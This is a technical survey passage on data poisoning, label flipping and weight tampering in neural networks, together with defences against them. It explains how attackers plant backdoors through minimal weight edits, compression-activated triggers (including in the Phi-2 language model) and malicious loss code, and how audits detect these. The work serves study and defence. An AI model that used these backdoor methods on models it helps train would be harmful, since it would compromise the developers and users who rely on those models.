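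They also prove a lower bound that applies to any architecture and to changes in several layers at once. Changing a prediction with margin m requires a weight change of size at least m/(√2 L), where L is an upper limit on how fast the logits change with the weights. For the output layer alone, L is ‖h‖, and the bound equals the exact minimum weight change.

For a five-layer network trained on artificial data, Evans and Tanner calculated the smallest edit that would change the prediction for one input. Its size was 0.421 in the first layer and 0.105 in the last. They also searched for edits by training one layer at a time with a penalty on large changes. Every edit that changed the prediction was larger than the calculated minimum, and the smallest in the last layer had a size of 0.112.

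In another experiment, closer to label flipping, they changed the label of one training point out of 1,000 and retrained a ten-layer linear network, again penalising changes to the weights. When they retrained only one layer at a time, the required change was largest in the first layer, dropped sharply in the second, rose gradually with depth, and fell again in the last. Retraining several layers together required a smaller total change. An edit is easiest to calculate in the output layer, but an attacker who wants the smallest possible change may do better by spreading it over several layers.

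### Protecting other inputs

Editing the rows also affects other inputs. It lowers the margin of spam over legitimate mail by m(h · h′)/‖h‖² for a message with feature vector h′. For a message with features (1, 1), the margin falls by 0.6, as it did with the false label.

To leave that message's margin unchanged, the attacker can use only the part of h perpendicular to (1, 1), which is (−0.5, 0.5). The edit then adds (−0.5, 0.5) to the legitimate row and subtracts it from the spam row, and its size rises from 0.316 to 1. Each additional protected input removes another direction the attacker could use, unless its feature vector is a linear combination of those already protected. If h is itself a linear combination of the protected inputs' feature vectors, no edit of this kind works.

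Changing a bias is much less selective than changing a weight because it adds the same amount to a logit for every input. Raising the legitimate bias by 1 brings the same spam message to the boundary, but it also reduces the margin of every other spam message by 1, including those that the weight edit doesn't affect. *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks for Security-Critical Applications* (2019) explains that a changed bias can cause an error either by raising a wrong class's logit above the correct class's or by lowering the correct class's logit below another's.

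In a two-class spam filter, changing one bias can reproduce the main effect of flipping labels in one direction. Relabelling a random share r of the spam as legitimate moves an ideal learner's spam threshold to 1/(2(1 − r)). Adding ln(1/(1 − 2r)) to the legitimate-class bias of a correctly trained ideal learner moves the threshold to the same value. For r = 0.2, the bias increases by about 0.51.

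### Experiments with biases and weights

Liu, Wei and colleagues proposed two attacks in *Fault injection attack on deep neural network* (2017). According to *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), the first raises one bias in the output layer, the one for the class the attacker wants. The second uses gradient descent to find changes to the weights. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) reports that the team tested both attacks only in simulation, on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, and that the second changed around 1,000 weights.

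Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Fault Sneaking Attack*, added a requirement to protect other inputs. The attacker chooses some images to move to specific wrong classes and others that should keep their correct ones. The method then looks for an edit that does both while changing as few parameters as possible. The table shows how many parameters it changed in each fully connected layer of an MNIST classifier when there were no other images to protect.

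| Layer | Parameters in the layer | Changed for 1 image | For 4 images | For 16 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 205,000 | 14,016 | 40,649 | 120,597 |
| Second | 40,200 | 5,390 | 14,086 | 34,069 |
| Last | 2,010 | 222 | 682 | 1,755 |

The last layer needed by far the fewest changes, at 222 parameters, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to its direct influence on the output. But that is 11% of the layer's parameters, compared with 7% in the first layer. These counts are not true minimums, since raising one class's bias far enough will move any single image into that class.

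When only the last layer's biases could be changed, the method changed two biases for one image and four for two images. It failed for four or more images. Changing a bias shifts that class's logit by the same amount for every image, so the attacker's demands can easily conflict. If one image has to move from class 1 to class 2 and another from class 2 to class 1, no pair of biases can do both.

Protecting more images preserved more of the classifier's accuracy. With 16 images to misclassify, accuracy on the MNIST test set fell from 99.5% to 29.7% when the method protected 34 others, but only to 96.9% when it protected 984. With one image to misclassify and 999 protected, accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points on MNIST and 1.0 on CIFAR-10. The smallest drops Liu and colleagues achieved for one image were 3.86 and 2.35 points, respectively. No matter how many images the attacker chose, only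 about ten changed class.

This attack is hard to notice from accuracy figures but can probably be detected in the weights. In one test, the method edited 1,026 parameters to change the classification of one image while preserving those of nine others. The edits had an L2 norm of 863, or a root mean square of roughly 27 per parameter. Trained weights are usually well below 1 in magnitude, so edits this large should stand out even without a clean copy for comparison.

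Edits can be much smaller than that. In *Incorrect by Construction*, Papusha, Wu and colleagues (2020) used a logic solver to make a small digit classifier classify a chosen 1 as a 7 while still classifying ten other chosen digits correctly. The solver could change only the biases, in any layer, each by at most 0.25. It either finds a suitable edit or proves that none exists, but the search took four hours even for this small network.

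Histograms of the biases looked much the same before and after, so Papusha and colleagues suggested that such tampering may be hard to detect. But the classifier's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 73.9% on 1s and from 93.0% to 87.4% overall, so a developer who checked each class separately would have noticed.

### Weight surgery on face recognition

Many face recognition systems have no fixed list of classes, so their last layer produces a feature vector for each photograph instead of logits. These systems treat two photographs as the same person if the angle between their vectors is small enough.

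Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, alter this layer by removing one direction from its output. The new weight matrix is (I − xxᵀ)W, where W is the original weight matrix and x is a unit vector in that direction. The attacker needs some photographs, but only of the people he wants to target, and doesn't need to train the model further.

To hide one person, the attacker removes the average direction of that person's feature vectors. Suppose two photographs of the person give (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0), which are about 11 degrees apart. Their average direction is the first coordinate, and removing it leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which point in opposite directions, so the system no longer matches them. Other people's vectors are usually almost at right angles to the removed direction, so they barely change.

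The attacker makes the system confuse two people by removing the difference between their average directions. If the averages are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), both become (0.5, 0.5, 0). This also spreads out the photographs within the merged group, so Zehavi and colleagues stretch the features along the shared direction to reduce the angles between them.

They tested both changes on FaceNet, a face recognition network. When they hid each of ten celebrities in turn, the system failed to match two photographs of the same celebrity 97.0% to 98.3% of the time. Accuracy on other people fell by at most 0.10 percentage points. With all ten changes in one model, that accuracy fell from 99.35% to 98.87%.

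Merging two people was less reliable. It succeeded 94.8% of the time for random pairs in the standard test, but 67.5% to 77.5% of the time in a harder test with a stricter matching threshold.

Zehavi and colleagues assume that the attacker downloads a public model, alters it and republishes it as a fine-tuned version. An inspector can look for missing directions by checking the rank of the weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions in the layer's output. Ordinary training almost always leaves the rank at its maximum, whereas each direction the attacker removes lowers it by one. The researchers also describe a way to hide the drop in rank by replacing the removed direction with one that the original layer ignored.

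Filling the gap should not fool an inspector who has the original model. Both the removal and the filler change the output only along x, so the difference between the new and old matrices has rank one, or two if the attacker also stretches the features. Ordinary fine-tuning on many photographs would usually change many more directions. But a low rank alone doesn't prove tampering, because LoRA also produces low-rank changes.

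### Backdoors that compression activates

Developers often compress a model before using it, for instance by rounding its weights, setting small ones to zero (pruning) or replacing a weight matrix with one of lower rank. An attacker who trains the model can prepare it so that compressing it activates a backdoor. Earlier researchers showed this for rounding and pruning, and Evans and Tanner extended it to rank reduction and to a language model.

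The attacker poisons 20% of the training set and adds the losses from two versions of the model. The first loss trains the full model to answer correctly even when the trigger is present, while the second trains the compressed model to give the attacker's answer when the trigger is present. In the image experiments, compression reduced the rank of only the last layer.

Rank reduction can change a model's predictions because a weight matrix is a sum of rank-one terms, and compression drops the smallest ones. If the dropped terms contribute more than the predicted class's entire lead over another class, the prediction changes. Training can therefore make the full model rely on those terms to resist the trigger, which can then work once compression removes them.

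The table gives accuracy and attack success rates in per cent before and after compression. SQuAD is a set of reading comprehension questions, and Phi-2 is a small language model from Microsoft.

| Model and data | Compression | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Rank 10 to 8 | 85.9 → 85.1 | 10.1 → 96.2 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Rank 10 to 8 | 93.7 → 93.3 | 10.0 → 98.4 |
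| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | Rank 200 to 190 | 58.3 → 57.2 | 0.7 → 99.4 |
| Phi-2, SQuAD | Rank 2,560 to 1,500, several layers | 84.0 → 77.5 | 45.5 → 86.0 |
| Phi-2, SQuAD | 20% of weights pruned | 90.0 → 64.5 | 32.0 → 99.3 |

The backdoor was dormant in the full image models. The attack's success rate was about 10%, as expected with ten classes if the trigger did nothing and a tenth of the test images already belonged to the target class.

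In Phi-2, the backdoor was already active before compression, and the trigger worked on a third to almost half of the questions. Pruning lowered the model's accuracy by 25 percentage points, compared with only 2.5 points for an ordinary backdoored Phi-2. The experiment shows that compression can strengthen a backdoor in a language model, but a developer who measured accuracy before and after pruning would have had good reason to investigate.

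The lower bound on weight changes can indicate how much compression is safe. For one input to a pruned ResNet18, with a margin of 2.55, the bound ruled out a change of class at 10% pruning, and the class changed at 17%. Evans and Tanner call this a provable threshold under their assumptions, but they had to estimate L numerically from the unpruned weights, so in practice the threshold is also an estimate.

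For Phi-2, the same bound suggested that reducing the rank to about 2,100 would not change the outputs on the samples they examined. An approximate version of their exact formula gave a limit of about 1,900, which they present as a guide to sensitivity rather than a guarantee. Their estimates suggested that Phi-2's later layers were more sensitive than its earlier ones.

### Compromised loss code

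Developers often take the code for the loss function from a shared library or another project. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2021) that an attacker who controls only this code can plant a backdoor. They call the attack blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model.

Malicious loss code can imitate label flipping by replacing y with a false label y′ just before it calculates the loss. The gradient becomes p − y′, as if the stored label were false, but the stored label stays correct. The attacker isn't limited by a flip budget and can falsify different labels on each pass. If the code relabels a new random fifth of the spam each time, the average gradient for each spam message is that of a soft label with 0.8 for spam and 0.2 for legitimate mail, and the network has no fixed set of false labels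 to memorise.

To plant a backdoor, the code also has to create inputs that contain the trigger. At each training step, it

1. calculates the normal loss on the current batch,
2. copies the batch in memory, adds the trigger to the copies and gives them the target label,
3. calculates a second loss on the copies,
4. and returns a weighted sum of the two losses.

The network doesn't learn the backdoor if the second loss has too little weight, and its clean accuracy suffers if that loss has too much. The attacker can't adjust the loss weights by hand because he can't see the results, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had the code recalculate them from the gradients of both losses. Their experiments included an ImageNet backdoor with a single-pixel trigger and a backdoor that switched a model from counting the people in a photograph to identifying them.

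This attack leaves evidence in the code and in the calculations the code performs during training, but no false labels or altered images on disk. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed comparing those calculations with a trusted record of the expected ones.

The p − y formula gives a simpler check for false labels. With ordinary labels and cross-entropy, the gradient at the logits should be negative only for the stored label's class, and its entries should add up to zero. Code that swaps labels fails this test, but the backdoor attack may pass it because the extra gradient comes from a separate batch. To catch that attack, the developer can recalculate the whole gradient for some batches with a plain loss function, using the same weights and random settings, and compare it with the training code's gradient. This covers only the batches checked.

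Reviewing the loss code would also miss tampering elsewhere in training. *FooBaR* (2021) describes an attack that disturbs the network's intermediate values during training so the attacker can manipulate the finished model later.

### When the label holder runs the last layers

In split training, two organisations train one network together without sharing all their data. One holds the inputs and runs the first layers, while the other holds the labels and runs the last layers. For example, a hospital might hold the scans and a laboratory might hold the diagnoses.

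For each example, the input holder sends the feature vector h. The label holder calculates the logits and the loss, updates W, and returns the gradient ∂L/∂h, which the input holder uses to train the earlier layers. A hostile label holder therefore controls the labels, the output layer and the loss, and can swap rows of W or edit the predictions at any time.

A hostile label holder can also damage the input holder's layers. For the spam message with h = (1, 2), an honest label holder would return the gradient (0.24, −0.33). With the false label "legitimate", the gradient is (−0.76, 0.67), which pushes the features towards the wrong class. A hostile label holder could also skip the loss calculation and return any vector it chose.

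The input holder sees neither W nor the labels, so it can't recalculate the gradient, but it can run a partial check if the label holder is supposed to run only an output layer. The entries of p − y add up to zero, so every honest gradient is a combination of differences between weight rows. With ten classes, all the gradients in a batch must lie within a nine-dimensional space, even if h has 512 dimensions. If they span more than nine, the label holder isn't following the procedure. The check can't detect false labels, and it doesn't work if the label holder runs several layers.

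If the input holder knows the true labels of a few examples, it can train its own small output layer on their features and test whether the classes are still easy to separate. This test checks the layers that the input holder keeps, but it cannot stop the label holder from changing the final predictions.

### Checking a model against a trusted copy

Any edit to a saved model changes its file, so the most direct way to detect one is to compare the file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, with that of a known good copy. Dumford and Scheirer (2018), in *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, recommend doing this regularly.

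One attack makes random changes to 1% of the weights in the first layer of a face recognition network and keeps the most useful ones. For 15% of the 150 pairs of people tested, the network then accepted one person as the other at least 40% of the time, while its accuracy on everyone else stayed within 1.5% of the original. Ordinary accuracy tests could easily miss this change, but a hash of the weights would reveal it.

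Dumford and Scheirer list three ways in which a hash check might fail:

- Some systems change their own weights at random while running, so the hash would never match. This is a problem only if the system saves the changed weights to the same file.
- An attacker who controls the operating system can show the checking program the original file while the classifier uses the altered one. The developer would have to run the check from a separate, trusted machine.
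- An attacker might build an altered file with the same hash if the hash function is weak. Matching a hash that already exists is much harder than creating two files that match each other, and a modern function such as SHA-256 makes both impractical.

A hash of the file also misses changes made to the weights after they are loaded into memory. To detect these, the developer can hash the loaded weights, or run a fixed set of inputs through the model and compare the logits with saved values. An edit too small to change any of the test predictions can still change the logits.

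If the output layer receives 200 features and the earlier layers are unchanged, the logits for 201 suitably varied inputs will reveal any change to W or b that is larger than rounding error. Each input's logits give one equation for each row of W, and 201 independent equations determine that row's 200 weights and its bias.

A matching hash shows only that the model is the one the developer approved. If the supplier prepared a backdoor for compression to activate, the original file still matches. Compression itself changes the hash, so the developer needs to test the compressed model again as a new model. *One-Bit Flip Is All You Need* describes a similar problem, in which an attacker who takes part in training can release a model designed so that changing very few of its stored bits later will misdirect it. Comparing the model with a reference copy from that supplier would reveal the later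 changes, but not the preparation that made them so effective.

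## Finding false labels and repairing the model

A trusted copy of a model does not help a developer who originally trained the model on false labels. The developer can look for suspect examples, delete or relabel them, and train again, or keep every example and change the training so that false labels have less effect.

Deleting suspect examples can work well even against a backdoor planted through labels alone, if the developer finds them with a network that never learned from those labels. In an October 2026 study, this removed the backdoor for one pair of classes, but for three harder pairs the trigger still worked on about a quarter of images. Training methods that tolerate false labels mainly protect against random mistakes, because most of them assume that false labels follow a simple pattern, and an attacker who picks individual examples can break that assumption.

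### Checking a label against its neighbours

A falsely labelled example usually sits among similar examples with correct labels. The relabelling defence by Paudice and colleagues uses this fact. For each training example, it finds the k nearest other examples and their most common label. If the share of neighbours with that label is at least a threshold η, set between 0.5 and 1, the defence gives the example that label. The developer can repeat the process until no labels change.

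The check is reliable when false labels are scattered. If an attacker flips a random 20% of the labels in a region that contains only spam, five or more of a message's ten nearest neighbours will have false labels only about 3% of the time.

Paudice and colleagues tested the defence against their own attack, which flips one label at a time. With 20% of the labels flipped and η = 0.5, the error was about the same as with clean labels for breast cancer diagnosis and spam detection, and slightly higher for handwritten digits. They chose k using 100 correctly labelled examples that the attacker could not change. The best k was larger when more labels were false.

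When there was no attack, the defence slightly increased the error, probably because it changed some correct labels where the classes overlap. The researchers expect these mistakes to affect both classes about equally and so do little harm. That seems less likely when one class is rare, because its examples are outnumbered wherever they overlap with a common class.

An attacker can also defeat the check by flipping the labels of similar examples together. If a spammer relabels a tight group of 30 near-identical advertisements, each one's ten nearest neighbours have the same false label, so the check flags none of them. The check may even give the false label to a correctly labelled advertisement in the middle of the group. Paudice and colleagues left such attacks to future work.

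### Confident Learning

A trained model's predictions can also expose a false label, as long as the model did not learn from that label. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, therefore split the training set into four parts and predict each part with a model trained on the other three. Their method then works as follows:

1. For each class, it averages the probability that the model gives to that class over all examples with that label. This average is the class's threshold.
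2. For each example, it finds the classes whose probability reaches their threshold, and picks the most probable of them as the likely true class.
3. If the likely true class differs from the label, it marks the label as false.
4. The developer deletes the marked examples and trains a new model, giving extra weight to classes that lost many examples.

The separate thresholds account for a model being more confident about some classes than others. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for spam and 0.6 for legitimate mail. The method marks a message labelled "spam" that has a 0.65 probability of being legitimate, because 0.65 is above the threshold for legitimate mail. It leaves alone a message labelled "legitimate" that has a 0.65 probability of being spam, because that message reaches neither threshold.

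Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every false label if the errors in the model's probabilities stay within certain limits and each label is more likely for its own class than for any other. The proof also assumes that the chance of a false label depends only on the true class. This assumption fits many honest mistakes. In ImageNet, for example, a leopard is more likely to have the label "jaguar" than "bathtub".

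An attacker can choose which examples within a class to relabel. If he relabels every advertisement for counterfeit pills as legitimate, the models trained on three parts of the data learn to classify such advertisements as legitimate, and their predictions match the false labels in the fourth part.

Confident Learning can be unreliable on data that has not been tampered with, too. In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), the label errors it found in CIFAR-10 did not match well with the ones people recognised.

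### Spectral methods

Spectral methods search a network's features for a group of examples that stands out from the rest of its class. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) designed the method in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* for backdoors in which the attacker stamps a trigger on some training images and relabels them. The network learns to rely on the trigger, so the stamped images have unusual feature vectors.

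For each label, the method takes the feature vectors h of all images with that label and calculates their mean μ. It then finds the direction v in which the vectors vary most. Each image's score is

((h − μ) · v)²

The developer deletes the images with the highest scores and retrains. The number deleted is 1.5 times the most poisoned images the developer expects.

Tran and colleagues prove that the score separates the two groups if the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is the largest variance within either group in any direction. When 5% of the class is poisoned, this condition requires the means to be at least about 11 standard deviations apart. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the method often found every poisoned image in tests on CIFAR-10. The method did not work on the raw pixels, where the trigger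 is too faint.

The method fails when clean images vary a lot in some direction unrelated to the attack. Suppose clean features have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and a tenth of the class is poisoned and shifted by 5 in the second direction. The first direction still has the greatest variance, and the poisoned images look normal along it.

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, showed that this is a common problem. With a one-pixel trigger and between 64 and 256 poisoned images, the earlier method deleted so many clean images that the retrained network was more vulnerable than with no defence. SPECTRE corrects for the natural variation first:

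1. It reduces the feature vectors of one class to a smaller number of dimensions, k.
2. It estimates the mean and covariance of the clean images, using a statistical method that a minority of outliers cannot distort much.
3. It rescales the features so that the clean images vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening.
4. It scores each image by how far it lies from the mean, giving more weight to directions in which the whitened data still vary too much.

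In the example above, whitening reduces the clean standard deviation to 1 in both directions. The poisoned images raise the variance in the second direction to about 3.25, so this direction now stands out.

The score in the last step is h̃ᵀQh̃ / Tr(Q), where h̃ is the whitened feature vector and Tr(Q) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Q. The matrix Q depends on a setting α. At α = 0 the score is the squared length of h̃ divided by k, and as α grows it approaches the squared distance along the single most variable direction. Hayase and colleagues used α = 4. In one test with 250 poisoned images and two triggers, this setting left 30 poisoned images in the training set, while scoring by length alone left 69 and scoring by the single direction left 97.

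SPECTRE needs an estimate of how many images the attacker poisoned, which a developer rarely has. It also needs a network whose features still separate the poisoned images from the rest. When an attack changes only labels, training tends to move the features of the relabelled images towards those of other images with the same label. In a fully collapsed network, their features equal the class mean, so no spectral score can distinguish them from the rest of the class.

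### The same test on different features

In an October 2026 study, Dey and Islam asked whether defences against FLIP, the label-only backdoor attack, struggle because of their test or because of the features they apply it to. They flipped 1,500 CIFAR-10 labels and scored each image by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours with a different label, varying only the network that supplied the features.

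They measured the result by AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen false label has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For the attack that makes the network classify dogs as cats,

- the features of a ResNet-32 trained on the false labels gave 0.546,
- the features of DINOv2, a public image network trained without labels, gave 0.967,
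- and the features of a ResNet-32 trained on the correct labels gave 0.995.

The last figure is a control, since a developer with correct labels would not need to search for false ones. It shows that a ResNet-32 can supply excellent features for this test, and that fitting the false labels ruins them. This agrees with the gradient from the output layer, which moves the features of a dog image relabelled as a cat towards those of cats.

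An option that needs less compute is to look for images on which the attacked network has a high loss. This method gave an AUROC of 0.757 for the same attack. To catch 90% of the false labels with it, a developer would also have to delete 29,393 correctly labelled images, more than half of the training set.

The test that did best in most comparisons uses class averages instead of neighbours. It averages the DINOv2 features for each label, drops the 20% of images in each class that are furthest from their class average, and recalculates the averages. An image is suspect if it is more similar to another class's average than to its own. The table compares this test with SPECTRE, using networks retrained on the remaining images. The last two columns are percentages, averaged over three training runs.

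| Attack and defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, no defence | 0 | 89.47 | 99.73 |
| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.94 | 0.97 |
| Truck to deer, class averages | 2,981 | 92.23 | 0.20 |
| Dog to cat, no defence | 0 | 89.33 | 94.67 |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.12 | 51.30 |
| Dog to cat, class averages | 2,728 | 91.88 | 24.30 |

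Jha and colleagues recommended SPECTRE against FLIP, and the truck result roughly matches the 91.47% accuracy and 1.7% attack success they reported. But SPECTRE deleted 20% of every class, while the audit deleted 6% of the training set and did slightly better. After the audit, clean accuracy was close to the 92.57% of a network trained on correct labels.

SPECTRE deletes so much partly because it isn't given the class that contains the false labels. When the researchers supplied the target class in the dog attack, SPECTRE caught 82.8% of the false labels, but 1,739 correctly labelled images were lost. The audit caught 90% with 2,082 lost, so the two were about equally efficient.

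Better features do not help every method. Activation clustering divides the images under each label into two groups and treats the smaller group as suspect. Within the target class of the dog attack, its AUROC fell from 0.903 on the attacked network's features to 0.122 on DINOv2's. The method does not compare images with their labels, so it depends on the attacked network's features to separate the relabelled images from the others. DINOv2 never learned the attack, so its features need not separate them.

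The audit also takes little compute. Running DINOv2 on the whole training set took about 8% as long as training one ResNet-32, and the developer can reuse the features for later audits. SPECTRE requires the developer to train one network on the suspect labels before searching and another on the remaining data afterward.

### Why the harder pairs resisted

After the audit, the trigger still worked on 24.3% of dogs, 24.4% of cats in the reverse attack, and 24.6% of cars in an attack that made the classifier label them as trucks. Without a defence, all three rates were above 94%. Some of the remaining errors are ordinary confusion between similar classes.

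Dey and Islam tried to predict which pairs would be difficult by counting the source-class images that already have at least half of their DINOv2 neighbours in the target class. An attacker could relabel those images without the neighbour test flagging them. The count was 0 for trucks and deer, 72 for cars and trucks, 82 for cats and dogs, and 265 for dogs and cats.

A developer can calculate this count only with correct labels, but it may explain why the audit removed the truck attack completely. The three higher counts did not predict how much of each attack would survive, because almost the same amount survived in all three cases. Of the 90 possible pairs in CIFAR-10, 29 have a count of zero, but the evidence that zero means safety comes from a single pair.

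The study used one dataset, one network design, one working trigger and one flip budget. DINOv2 is also unusually well suited to CIFAR-10. A nearest-neighbour classifier using its features labels 96.3% of the images correctly, but the features may be much less useful for medical scans or satellite pictures. An attacker who knows how the audit works can choose flips that weaken it.

### When better detection gives a worse model

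A method that ranks false labels better does not always produce a safer model. For the dog attack, Confident Learning had a slightly higher AUROC than the class-average audit (0.959 against 0.951), with both using DINOv2 features. When Dey and Islam deleted the same number of images with each method and retrained, the attack succeeded 67.3% of the time after Confident Learning and 25.7% after the audit.

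AUROC measures the whole ranking, but a developer deletes only the images at the top. If every false label ranks above 95% of the correct ones, the AUROC is 0.95. With 48,500 correct labels, as many as 2,425 could still rank above all the false ones. In that case, a developer who deleted the top 2,400 images would remove only correctly labeled ones.

A measure called AUPRC gives more weight to the top of the ranking. The audit scored clearly higher on it, at 0.727 against 0.353, but AUPRC was not fully reliable either. For the truck and dog attacks, a refined version of the neighbour test scored higher than the simple version on both AUROC and AUPRC, yet the networks retrained after using it were slightly more vulnerable. This could happen if some flips matter more to the backdoor than others, since both measures count every false label equally. A developer who wants to compare audits therefore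 has to retrain and test the model, which is difficult without knowing the trigger.

### Starting from verified examples

Most of the methods so far use no verified examples, and Paudice and colleagues used their verified examples only to choose k. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a small set of examples that an expert has inspected. In its main experiments on CIFAR-10, this set contains two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones.

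SAGE compares images using a network trained on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100. For each remaining training image i, it calculates

ĝ_i = Σ_j exp(τ s_ij) g_j / Σ_j exp(τ s_ij)

where the sums run over the verified images, s_ij is the similarity between images i and j, and g_j is 1 if verified image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The setting τ controls how strongly the closest images dominate. SAGE deletes image i if ĝ_i is at least 0.5. Since there are 20 clean images and only two poisoned ones, an image must be clearly more similar to the poisoned ones for SAGE to delete it.

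Against three attacks that aim to get a single image misclassified, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average and deleted no more than 2% of the training set. At most 5% of the attacks then succeeded. SAGE was less effective against four backdoor attacks, whose triggers still worked on 13% to 46% of test images. The verified clean images had to cover every class. With a randomly chosen set, SAGE deleted about 1,500 to 2,200 clean training images, compared with about 200 for a balanced set.

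All seven attacks alter images and leave their labels correct, so these results are not evidence about label flipping. The formula does not use the label of the image it scores, so if an attacker relabels a truck as a deer without altering the picture, SAGE gives it the same score as it would with the correct label. To find flipped labels, the method would have to compare images with their labels.

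Verifying a few examples may still suit label flipping, because an inspector can recognise a truck labelled "deer" much more easily than a subtly altered image. But finding the first false labels takes more work than the number 22 suggests. If 1% of the training set is poisoned, an inspector who picks images at random has to check about 200 to find two poisoned ones.

### Correcting for a known error rate

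If a developer knows how often each class receives each false label, training can allow for the false labels without identifying any of them individually. These rates are the entries of the noise matrix E, which turns true class probabilities into label probabilities. The network still outputs probabilities p for the true classes, but the developer multiplies them by Eᵀ before calculating the loss. The loss then compares the given label with predicted label probabilities that account for false labels.

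Suppose an attacker relabels a random 20% of spam as legitimate and leaves all other labels unchanged. If the network gives a message a probability q of being spam, the corrected probability is 0.8q for the label "spam" and 1 − 0.8q for the label "legitimate".

For a message with q = 0.99 and the false label "legitimate", the ordinary loss is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, and the corrected loss is −ln 0.208, or about 1.6. The gradient on the spam logit falls by a larger factor, from 0.99 to about 0.04, because the corrected loss assumes that a fifth of spam has this label. The correction does not change the gradient for a message labelled "spam".

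The correction also restores the decision threshold. If 62% of messages of a certain kind are spam, only 49.6% are now labeled "spam", so an ideal learner without the correction would let them through. With the correction, the ideal learner finds the spam probability q by solving 0.8q = 0.496, which gives q = 0.62, and blocks them.

Developers usually have to estimate the matrix. Confident Learning does this from its counts of marked labels. Northcutt and colleagues compared their method with the earlier S-Model, which learns the noise during training with an extra softmax layer. An error in the estimate matters most when many labels are false. If 90% of spam had the label "legitimate", the correction would multiply any error in the observed share of spam labels by ten.

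The correction fails if the attacker chooses which spam to relabel. Suppose advertisements for counterfeit pills make up a fifth of all spam, and the attacker relabels all of them and nothing else. The noise matrix is the same as before, but every pill advertisement is now labeled "legitimate". The network fits these labels best with q = 0, so the advertisements still reach the inbox.

The correction can even cause new mistakes here. Suppose another kind of message is spam 45% of the time and all its labels are correct. Training sets the network's output q so that 0.8q = 0.45, which makes q about 0.56. The network therefore blocks these messages, although most are legitimate. The rDPO loss for preference labels has the same weakness.

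### Limiting the effect of each label

Other methods try to stop any single label from having much influence. In their 2011 paper on label flipping, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov proposed one for support vector machines. Training such a machine is equivalent to choosing the example weights α_i to minimise

½ Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j) − Σ_i α_i

subject to limits on the weights. The labels enter this sum through the products y_i y_j. If each label has an independent chance μ of being flipped, the average product for two different examples shrinks by a factor of (1 − 2μ)². The product of a label with itself is always 1. The correction therefore multiplies every kernel value between two different examples by (1 − 2μ)² and leaves each example's kernel value with itself unchanged.

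With μ = 0.2, the factor is 0.36. This is the same as multiplying every kernel value by 0.36 and adding a penalty of 0.32 Σ_i α_i² K(x_i, x_i). One example with a weight of 10 adds 100 to the sum of squares, while ten examples with a weight of 1 add 10. The machine therefore spreads its weights over more examples, so a few flipped ones have less influence. But the formula assumes independent random flips, and an attacker who flips a large group of similar examples can still move the boundary, because the weight is already spread across the group.

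Robust losses reduce the effect of false labels on neural networks. With cross-entropy, a false label has a large effect when the network confidently predicts another class. The loss 1 − p_y is at most 1, and its gradient at the logits is p_y(p_k − y_k), the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p_y. If the network gives the labelled class a probability of 0.01, the label has a hundredth of the effect it would have with cross-entropy.

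This loss tolerates evenly spread noise. With C classes and a share ρ of false labels, the average loss on an example is

(1 − ρC/(C − 1))(1 − p_c) + ρ

where c is the true class. As long as ρ is below (C − 1)/C, the same predictions minimise this as would minimise the loss on correct labels.

However, a robust loss does not undo flips in one direction. Among messages that are spam 62% of the time, 50.4% of the labels are now "legitimate", and the average loss is lowest when the network predicts "legitimate" with certainty. The threshold for blocking a message is 0.625, the same as with cross-entropy.

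Robust losses also slow down learning from correct labels to which the network assigns a low probability, p_y. At the start of training with 100 classes, p_y is about 0.01 for every example, so every gradient is about a hundred times smaller than with cross-entropy. Rare or unusual examples may have little effect for much longer. Symmetric cross-entropy is a compromise that adds a term that behaves like 1 − p_y to the ordinary loss. When Northcutt and colleagues ran tests on CIFAR-10, deleting suspect examples worked better than symmetric cross-entropy and six other methods, though the false labels followed fixed rates for each class.

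### Replacing the output layer

A developer who has some correctly labelled examples can discard the output layer's W and b, freeze the rest of the network, and train a new output layer on those examples. This is much faster than retraining the whole network, and it removes any changes the attacker made to the output layer itself, including direct edits.

Replacing the output layer works best when training on the false labels did not change the earlier layers. The backdoor that Jha and colleagues planted in a frozen vision transformer was entirely in the output layer's weights W and biases b, so a new output layer trained on correct labels would be free of the attacker's influence.

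The developer should train a new layer from scratch instead of adjusting the old one. In the network with one feature for truck shape and another for stripes, the attacker gave stripes a large weight in favour of "deer". If none of the trusted images has stripes, the stripe feature is zero for all of them, and so is the gradient (p_k − y_k)h for its weight. Further training of the old layer would therefore leave the attacker's weight in place unless a penalty on large weights shrank it. In a new layer, a stripe weight that starts at zero would stay at zero, so stripes would have no effect on the output.

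No output layer can separate two classes if the earlier layers give them the same features. If false labels have trained a network to turn both pill advertisements and legitimate mail into h = (2, 1), then Wh + b is the same for both, whatever W and b are. If a small difference remains, a new output layer needs large weights to use it, and those weights also magnify random variation in the features.

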